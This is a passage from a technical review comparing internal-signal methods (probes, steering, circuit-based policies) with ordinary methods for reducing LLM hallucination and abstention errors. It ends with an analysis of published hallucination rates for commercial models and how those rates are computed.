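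The probe transferred well to question answering in another dataset (0.84 to 0.94) but poorly to summaries (0.64 to 0.70). It also needs a new threshold wherever hallucinations are rarer than in its training data. More importantly, Rathmayr and colleagues tested only detection. No system used the score to withhold or rewrite answers, so there is not yet any measured reduction in hallucinations compared with the same retrieval system without the probe.

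### Attention signals as a training reward

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, from October 2026, does use an internal signal to change a retrieval system. The system has three parts, which share one language model but have separate LoRA adapters. The first rewrites the question, the second selects passages from a fixed set, and the third writes the answer. All three receive the same reward:

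*R* = *F* − 0.08*H*

*F* measures the word overlap between the answer and a reference answer, and *H* is an estimated risk of hallucination between 0 and 1. A small network computes *H* from the sizes of selected attention heads' outputs as the model processes the answer. The researchers trained this network on true and false answers from TruthfulQA, then froze it. Its AUROC on new TruthfulQA answers was 0.76.

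With Qwen3 8B, 21.2% of the trained system's answers on RAGTruth contained unsupported claims, compared with 32.0% for MMOA-RAG, the best earlier system. With Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B, the reductions were 5.6 and 3.3 percentage points. A second automatic judge gave similar rates for the new system. However, MMOA-RAG is a different system, so these differences do not isolate the effect of the attention signal. The researchers did train their own system without the signal, and again with the values of *H* shuffled between answers, but reported only how well the answers matched the references:

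| Qwen3 8B on RAGTruth | Recall | Exact match | Word overlap | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMOA-RAG | 46.0 | 39.6 | 46.3 | 32.0% |
| New system without the signal | 43.8 | 36.0 | 44.4 | Not reported |
| New system with shuffled signal | 38.2 | 37.5 | 46.2 | Not reported |
| New system with the signal | 48.1 | 38.2 | 47.9 | 21.2% |

The signal therefore added 4.3 points of recall and 3.5 points of word overlap compared with the same system without it. Its effect on the hallucination rate is unknown. Shuffled scores contain no information about individual answers, yet they produced about half the gain in word overlap and more than two thirds of the gain in exact matches. They also lowered recall sharply, so the real signal probably contributed something.

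The researchers did not report whether abstention changed, so a fall in hallucinations could also hide such a change. In one of their examples, the question was why a Russian grand duke's wife had died, and the selected passages did not give a cause. The system answered "not mentioned", which was correct given those passages. The attention signal rated this answer as high-risk, so training penalised the system for abstaining.

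## Direct comparisons between internal and ordinary methods

Many of the gains reported for probes, steering and attention signals were measured against an unmodified model, or against a system that differed in several other ways. Such comparisons can't show whether an ordinary method would have worked as well. A few studies have tested both kinds of method on the same models and questions. Internal signals did well against simple measures of output uncertainty, but had only a small advantage over well-trained ordinary methods. The only policy built on a circuit has not been tested against those methods.

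### An abstention policy built on a circuit

Nguyen and colleagues located the components that drive a model's choice between answering and abstaining, then trained a small neural network to make that choice instead. The network's inputs are the contributions of these 16 to 64 components at the end of the prompt and a few summaries, such as the average contribution. It estimates the probability that the question is answerable, and the system abstains if that probability is below a threshold set on separate questions.

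The table shows averages over ten models and three question sets, mostly calculated from the published results for each model. Half the questions were answerable, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.53 |
| Feedback from reviewer models | 0.668 | 0.67 |
| The model's own choice | 0.692 | 0.78 |
| Same network, random components | 0.694 | 0.76 |
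| HaMI (full hidden states) | 0.792 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression, circuit components | 0.798 | Not reported |
| Neural network, circuit components | 0.814 | 0.86 |

With random components, the policy did no better than the model's own choice, so the selection of components matters. But random components are a lenient control. Before running their causal procedure, the researchers had shortlisted components whose contributions differed between answerable and unanswerable questions. Training the same network on the top components from that shortlist would show whether the causal procedure improved on this simple filter.

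The circuit policy beat HaMI on 20 of 30 combinations of model and question set, by about 2 points on average. The average lead was less than 1 point when logistic regression replaced the neural network. HaMI also has a different purpose, which is to find the tokens in a response that best indicate hallucination. The baselines did not include a plain probe on the full activations at the end of the prompt, which would have been a closer match. Semantic entropy did badly, probably because a model can give the same unsupported answer every time.

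The policy cut false abstention from 0.320 to 0.127. To see what happened to false commitment, we can use the fact that half the questions were answerable:

accuracy = 1 − (false abstention + false commitment) / 2

false commitment = 2 × (1 − accuracy) − false abstention

For the original models, this gives 2 × 0.308 − 0.320 = 0.296. For the policy, it gives 2 × 0.186 − 0.127 = 0.245. False commitment therefore fell by only 5 points while false abstention fell by 19, so about four fifths of the improvement came from fewer needless abstentions. The paper's appendix gives enough detail to repeat the calculation for each question set:

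| | False abstention | False commitment |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ (unsettled questions) | 24% → 7% | 35% → 8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading passages) | 25% → 12% | 42% → 39% |
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 47% → 19% | 12% → 26% |

Nearly all of the reduction in false commitment came from the unsettled questions. False commitment more than doubled on multi-step questions and rose overall in four of the ten models.

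This partly reflects where the threshold was set. The policy answered 56% of all questions, compared with 49% for the original models, and 22% of the questions it answered were unanswerable, down from 30%. It was therefore better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, and a stricter threshold would have reduced false commitments further. On two new question sets and two larger models, the policy improved on the model's own decisions about whether to answer in all 24 combinations, by 6.9 points on average, and beat HaMI in 19.

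The scores measure only whether the model should answer, not whether its answers are correct. When the policy overrides a model that was about to abstain, another method is still needed to make the model answer, and that answer may be wrong. The baselines also didn't include a model trained to abstain or one with retrieval. Retrieval could do little for unsettled questions, but it might have found the missing documents for the MuSiQue questions, which were unanswerable only because the researchers had removed a supporting document.

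### Probes and fine-tuned confidence

Someone with a set of graded answers can use them to train a probe or to fine-tune the model to judge its own answers. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared these options on three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and their chat versions. They trained three kinds of classifier on about 20,000 graded answers:

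- a probe, here a small neural network that reads the last layer of the unchanged model
- the same probe with LoRA adapters
- LoRA adapters with a written question asking whether the answer is correct, so that the model replies by choosing one of two options

The tests used MMLU's exam questions, in their usual multiple-choice form and with the options removed. The plain probe beat prompting and sampling on multiple choice, but good results on open questions required fine-tuning the network. The fine-tuned version with a written question also performed better when the format changed. After training on multiple-choice questions, it outperformed a probe trained on open questions when tested on open ones. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000.

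Two further experiments suggest that the plain probe learned little about the model's own knowledge. In one, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original grades, so a classifier could learn only which questions tended to be hard. Fine-tuning on this data worked about as well as the plain probe, though clearly worse than fine-tuning on the real answers. In the other, they trained a classifier on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model produces from the text alone. This classifier also performed about as well as the probe.

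This comparison probably underestimates probes, because the researchers used only the last layer. But the benefit of fine-tuning is consistent with Obeso and colleagues' tests, in which LoRA probes outperformed linear ones.

An earlier comparison, *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024), found that a trained probe was the most reliable measure of confidence across eight models. It acknowledged that the probe had an advantage because the other methods used no training examples. Together, the two studies suggest that having graded answers matters at least as much as reading activations.

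### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of steering with ordinary methods, though it is not about hallucination. It tested whether methods could detect 500 concepts in text, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and make Gemma 2 models mention them. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

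| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |

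The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and the worst for steering, as in the truthfulness experiments of Li and colleagues and of Sadeghi and Becker. Using labelled examples to choose the autoencoder feature greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. The detection scores are weak evidence of performance on harder tasks, because counting words alone gave an AUROC of 0.914.

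Some of the weakness of the sparse autoencoders came from poor labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to topics using the tags people had put on online forum posts. Features chosen this way steered Gemma 2 9B much better, close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, but prompting was still ahead. The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because its score came from the original concepts and might have been higher on the new topics, as the prompting score was. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

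These results apply only partly to hallucination. An instruction is all a model needs to mention a bridge, but to avoid false statements it also needs a way to identify which of its statements are false. Steering a model towards saying "I don't know", however, is much like steering it towards a topic, so the steering studies should have compared their vectors with a plain instruction to abstain when unsure, at the same coverage.

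### Using hidden states to decide when to search

Retrieval takes time and can introduce errors, so some systems search only when the model seems to need help. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, describes several triggers for a search, including low token probabilities, disagreement between answers, and signals from the model's internal states, which SeaKR, CtrlA and UAR use. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds a much simpler trigger, the popularity of the person or thing in the question. Popularity is a rough outside measure of the familiarity that Ferrando and colleagues found inside models.

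*Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared searching only when the model is uncertain with searching every time and with more elaborate systems. The uncertainty-based methods gave better answers to questions that need only one fact and similar answers to multi-step questions. They needed fewer than one search and at most two calls to the model per question. However, these results use whichever uncertainty measure did best on each dataset, and a developer would have to choose one in advance. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) cites what appears to be the same comparison, covering 35 methods, as evidence that simple uncertainty estimates often match complex systems.

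Two newer proposals use probes to make the decision with less computation. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (2026) trains one probe to predict how often relevant information occurred in a body of text, as a sign of missing knowledge, and another to predict entropy, as a sign of conflicting knowledge. The second probe imitates an existing measure of uncertainty, so its main benefit is avoiding the need to sample several answers.

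*Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) describes a method called Internal Prober. The model processes the question once alone and once with five retrieved passages, and the method uses the hidden states to predict how much the passages would improve the answer. This avoids generating and comparing two answers, but it still requires the search. The prediction could still help a system ignore unhelpful passages.

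None of this shows that using hidden states reduces hallucination more than using output uncertainty. A direct test would let each method trigger a search on the same share of questions, then count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. It should also include a system that searches on randomly chosen questions, because more searching usually helps, however the questions are chosen.

### Abstention training at equal coverage

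Models trained to abstain often look better because they answer fewer questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three such models with retrieved documents. One, with 3 billion parameters, correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions. When given the same prompt template without training, the original model abstained on about 76% of unanswerable questions and attempted about 76% of answerable ones. The prompt alone therefore accounted for most of the rise in correct abstentions, and it led to far fewer abstentions on answerable questions.

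The best comparison so far avoids this problem by holding coverage equal. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three methods: R-Tuning, which a different team developed; *TruthRL*'s three-way reward; and UCPO, a newer method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. They applied each method to Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had the models answer three sets of factual questions from memory.

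Each trained model was compared with a model that had no abstention training. The second model answered every question, and its least confident answers were then withheld until it attempted the same share of questions as the trained model. The system with the lower rate of wrong answers per attempt is better, because at equal coverage it also gives more right answers.

They explain the differences with the formula

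*r* = *r*₀ / *c* − *A* − *D* (1 − *c*) / *c*

where *r* is the share of attempts that are wrong, *r*₀ is the share of all questions that the original model gets wrong without abstaining, and *c* is the coverage. *A* measures better answering, as the number of errors corrected minus the number of right answers spoiled, divided by the number of attempts. *D* measures better selection, as the share of withheld questions that the original model had got wrong.

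For example, suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. A method abstains on 300 questions, including 240 that the model got wrong, and corrects a net 35 errors among the 700 it attempts. That leaves 400 − 240 − 35 = 125 errors, or 18% of attempts. With the same abstentions but no corrections, there would be 160 errors, or 23%.

With the three-way reward, *D* averaged 84.3%. Withholding the original model's answers gave 84.6% when based on semantic entropy and 59.5% when based on token probability. Abstention training was therefore no better than semantic entropy for selecting which answers to withhold. Its advantage came from *A*, which averaged 5 points, because the training had also made the models better at answering.

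This led Zhang and colleagues to separate the two tasks. They trained each model only for accuracy, using the same two-way reward as in the *TruthRL* experiment, and then withheld answers using semantic entropy or a probe. Each row below shows the average share of attempts that were wrong at the coverage of one abstention-trained method:

| Coverage set by | That method | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
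|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| Three-way reward | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than withholding the original model's uncertain answers. The three-way reward did much better. Accuracy training with a probe had a lower error rate than the three-way reward in 17 of 27 comparisons, which covered three versions of the reward that scored abstaining differently. Its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average, but that lead came entirely from Qwen3 8B, where it was 5 points. On the other two models, the three-way reward was slightly ahead.

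A threshold is also easier to adjust than a trained model. When the researchers raised the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5, coverage changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings, sometimes in the wrong direction. The same change more than doubled abstention in Llama in the original *TruthRL* experiment, but that test used retrieved documents and different questions. The reward may therefore control abstention less reliably than the incentive account implies.

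### Do internal signals add to ordinary methods?

In the same table, the probe was slightly worse than semantic entropy in the original models but 1 to 3 points better after accuracy training. This training often weakened the models' output-based confidence signals, especially in Llama, while a probe refitted to the trained model stayed about as accurate as before. Accuracy training made a larger difference than the probe, lowering the error rate by about 4 to 5 points when the probe was used to choose which answers to withhold.

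The probe also learned from graded answers, while semantic entropy used none. A classifier fine-tuned on the same graded answers, like the one Kapoor and colleagues recommend, might have done as well or better. But the probe takes much less compute to run than semantic entropy.

Rathmayr and colleagues also found gains from combining a probe with a text-based detector, but only in detection. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) uses a model's internal beliefs to choose examples for abstention training, aiming to reduce both false abstentions and hallucinations. This could help with the conflicting labels that cause some false abstentions after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a probe to a model already trained to abstain is less flexible, because the probe can withhold more answers but can't recover those the model has declined to give.

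### What a decisive test would hold equal

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) argues for comparing abstention training with cheap prompting and answer selection under a common evaluation rule. To settle whether internal methods add anything, such a test would need to hold five things equal:

- The model. Every method should start from the same weights, and any extra accuracy training should be available to all of them.
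- The questions. These should include ordinary questions as well as unanswerable ones, because a policy can do well on one kind and badly on the other.
- Coverage. The researchers should report right and wrong answers at several fixed levels, with random withholding as a baseline.
- Labelled data. If a probe learns from 5,000 graded answers, a fine-tuned classifier should get the same 5,000.
- Computing cost. This includes training, extra samples, searches and the work of finding a circuit.

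The test would also have to be large. If about 27% of attempts are wrong, reliably detecting a difference of 1.5 percentage points takes roughly 14,000 attempts per method when the methods are tested on different questions. It usually takes fewer when they are tested on the same ones.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison because they matched the models, training questions and coverage, and included abstention training. They did not test retrieval, unanswerable questions or any circuit-based method. Nguyen and colleagues tested a circuit-based policy against other internal methods, but did not match coverage or include abstention training. Goodfire measured its 58% reduction only against the original model.

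The two approaches would be easy to combine. A circuit-based policy, retrained to predict wrong answers instead of unanswerable questions, could replace the probe in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Nguyen and colleagues found the circuit in about half an hour on one processor for models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, so computing time is not much of an obstacle. If the policy beat a plain probe trained on the same answers, that would be the first good evidence that knowing the circuit helps reduce hallucination.

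## Hallucination rates of deployed models

Outsiders comparing commercial models can't match them on training data or coverage the way Zhang and colleagues matched open models. They can usually see only the answers, so they measure how often each model guesses, but they don't know how its developer built it. Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

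In autumn 2026, leading models differed widely in their hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as how often a model guesses on the questions it doesn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

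### Accuracy beside the rate

The rate's denominator leaves out right answers, so GPT-6.2 Astra got far fewer than 59% of all the questions wrong. If *c* is the share of questions answered correctly and *h* is the hallucination rate, the share answered wrongly is

*w* = *h*(1 − *c*)

The firm also publishes a net score, *s* = *c* − *w*, so a missing accuracy figure can be worked out from the other two:

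*c* = (*s* + *h*) / (1 + *h*)

Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which implies an accuracy of 0.98 / 1.50, or about 65%. Artificial Analysis lists an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 for Claude Fable 5.2, which imply a hallucination rate of about 57%. The firm's announcement gives only an accuracy rank for GPT-6.2 Astra, second to Fable 5.2, so Astra's accuracy should lie between 65% and 79%. The other figures in this table follow from the same formulas. The last column ignores partly correct answers.

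| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | 65–79% | 12–21% | 9–14% | 14–24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 57% | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

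The Gemini models are still the most reliable when they answer, but the gap is much smaller than the gap in hallucination rates. Fable's hallucination rate is about 14 times Argon's, while its error rate per attempt is about three times Argon's.

Argon attempted about half the questions, compared with 91% for Fable. Withholding Fable's answers at random until it attempted the same share would leave it with about 43% of all questions right and 7% wrong. Argon got 48% right and 2% wrong, so it must be fairly good at choosing which questions to decline. A fairer comparison would withhold Fable's least confident answers first, which would probably improve Fable's results a lot.

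Which model is better for a given use depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable's net value is 79 − 12*k* and Carbon's is 58 − 5*k*. Fable is better when *k* is below about 3.

### What else moves the rate

A model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns more facts. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20 has a rate of 20/40, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it had abstained on, it makes the same 20 mistakes, but its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%. This may partly explain why the two most accurate models in the table have the highest rates.

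The same arithmetic affects the firm's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. In the latest version, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. If non-hallucination means 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model with Fable's results could change 1% of its responses with these effects on its index score:

| Change | Effect in index points |
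|---|---|
| Wrong answers become abstentions | +0.24 |
| Wrong answers become right answers | +0.21 |
| Abstentions become right answers | −0.04 |

Kalai and colleagues wanted popular benchmarks to stop rewarding guesses, and this index doesn't reward them. But for a model that already answers most questions correctly, it would reward an abstention slightly more than a correct answer. A penalty for each wrong answer, as in the net score, would avoid this problem.

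Very small models can also have low rates. LFM3-1.7B, with about 1.7 billion parameters, had the third-lowest rate on the current test, at 8%. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis listed the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B as the lowest, at 1%. Models of this size can store relatively few facts, so they probably got these rates by declining to answer most of the questions.

Changing the questions affected some models far more than others. For the current version, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. Argon's rate fell from 15%, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), to 4%. The rate for GPT-6 Astra, which was released before GPT-6.2, only fell from 51% to 50%. Argon had few apparent errors to begin with, so faulty questions may have caused a larger share of them. Whatever the reason, rates from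 the two versions aren't comparable.

Memorised questions don't seem to be a major problem. Models that had trained on the public questions should have done better on them, but across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a question before answering, can also affect the hallucination rate. Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. This is consistent with *AbstentionBench*, which found that longer reasoning generally made models worse at abstaining. But Fable 5.2's published scores imply similar rates, 57–59%, at its three highest effort settings.

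### From one release to the next

One of the largest recent improvements came with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. The breakdown below is calculated from these figures and the firm's accuracy figure for Astra, 63%. The last row shows what would have happened if Sol had withheld answers at random until it attempted only as many questions as Astra.

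| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 3% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, random withholding | 50% | 32% | 18% | 39% |

Wrong answers fell by 19 points, and declining questions at random would account for only 6 of those points. Astra was therefore better at choosing what to answer, knew more of the answers, or both. The hallucination rate later rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the revised questions. Without exact accuracy figures for both models, it isn't clear whether the newer one makes more mistakes or has just learned the answers to some questions that the older one declined.

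Guessing fell in several steps across Google's models. *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, a report by the technology news site The Decoder, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate 38 points below that of Gemini 3 Pro. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the older questions, but it was 5 points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On the revised questions, Carbon was 10 points more accurate than Argon but gave about twice as many wrong answers.

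Models with similar net scores can give very different numbers of wrong answers. In September, Argon had a net score of 42 and GPT-6 Astra had 43, but Astra gave about two and a half times as many wrong answers, offset by more right ones.

Progress has been large over a longer period. When it launched the test in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Fable 5.2 now gives more than six right answers for each wrong one, even though the firm has removed many easy questions.

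Developers also publish their own rates, which can be much lower. On OpenAI's internal test, GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol had 12.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that the company changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours of publishing them, then changed them back by the next day. The lower figures would have raised the apparent reduction from about two thirds to almost four fifths. OpenAI said it had fixed its launch figures to give its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test set-up.

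OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, devotes about one page to hallucinations, including a subsection on cases that users had flagged. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the card didn't give the number of test items. Without knowing the questions and how many there were, a reader can't tell how OpenAI's 4.2% relates to the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured.

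### Famous and little-known people

Average rates also don't show how a model's behaviour varies with the subject. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models, without search access, about 4,685 people and things. Each prompt gave a name and a short description, such as a person's job and field, and told the model to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognise the name. A separate model judged whether the reply contained a specific, true fact that the description didn't give away. Each subject's recognition score, NameRank, is the share of the 36 models whose replies met this test.

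| Subject | Average recognition |
|---|---|
| Invented people | 2% or less |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Computer science faculty | 55% |
| Open-source software projects | 87% |
| Named machine-learning methods | 92% |

The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun scored 100%, but a model asked about an olympiad medallist usually answered "unknown". Models therefore often abstained on people with little public record, at least when the prompt explicitly allowed it. Ordinary users rarely add this instruction, so models may make up more biographies in everyday use.

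NameRank scores both "unknown" and a made-up biography as zero, so it doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates. With a recognition rate of 12%, up to 88% of the replies could be abstentions.

The name in the prompt explained 56% of the variation in recognition, while the choice of model explained 9%. Models thus seem to share many gaps in their knowledge of people and projects. The results on AA-Omniscience suggest that they differ much more in how they respond when they lack the answer.

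Li and Shi also tested whether models can report what they know. They conclude that these reports reflect how prominent something is likely to be in training text rather than the model's own knowledge. This conclusion resembles Lindsey and colleagues' explanation of Claude 3.5 Haiku's error about Karpathy's paper. The two results support each other to some extent because they come from very different methods. However, a self-report doesn't show which features caused it.

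### What lowered the rates

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment for the model as a whole. Any of these could have lowered its hallucination rate. Better pre-training could have supplied missing facts, reinforcement learning could have rewarded abstentions, and alignment training could have made the model more willing to admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis attributes part of Argon's higher ranking to fewer hallucinations but doesn't identify what Google changed.

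The rates also can't show whether mechanistic accounts reduced hallucination, because a new release usually differs from the previous one in several ways. Models from different companies differ even more, including in size, training data and post-training. A tested product may also use more than one model. The firm labels its Fable 5.2 results "Default Fallback", which appears to mean that another model answers some of the requests.

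A company could lower a product's hallucination rate by using a probe to withhold doubtful answers, by steering the model, or by training it to abstain, and all three could look the same to a user. The rate is therefore no evidence of whether a product uses a probe or steering.

To attribute a lower hallucination rate to one method, a developer would have to compare two versions of a model that differ only in that method. *TruthRL* made this comparison for abstention rewards in small models. The test would be much easier for a probe or steering vector in a commercial product, since the developer could turn the probe or vector off and ask the same questions again.
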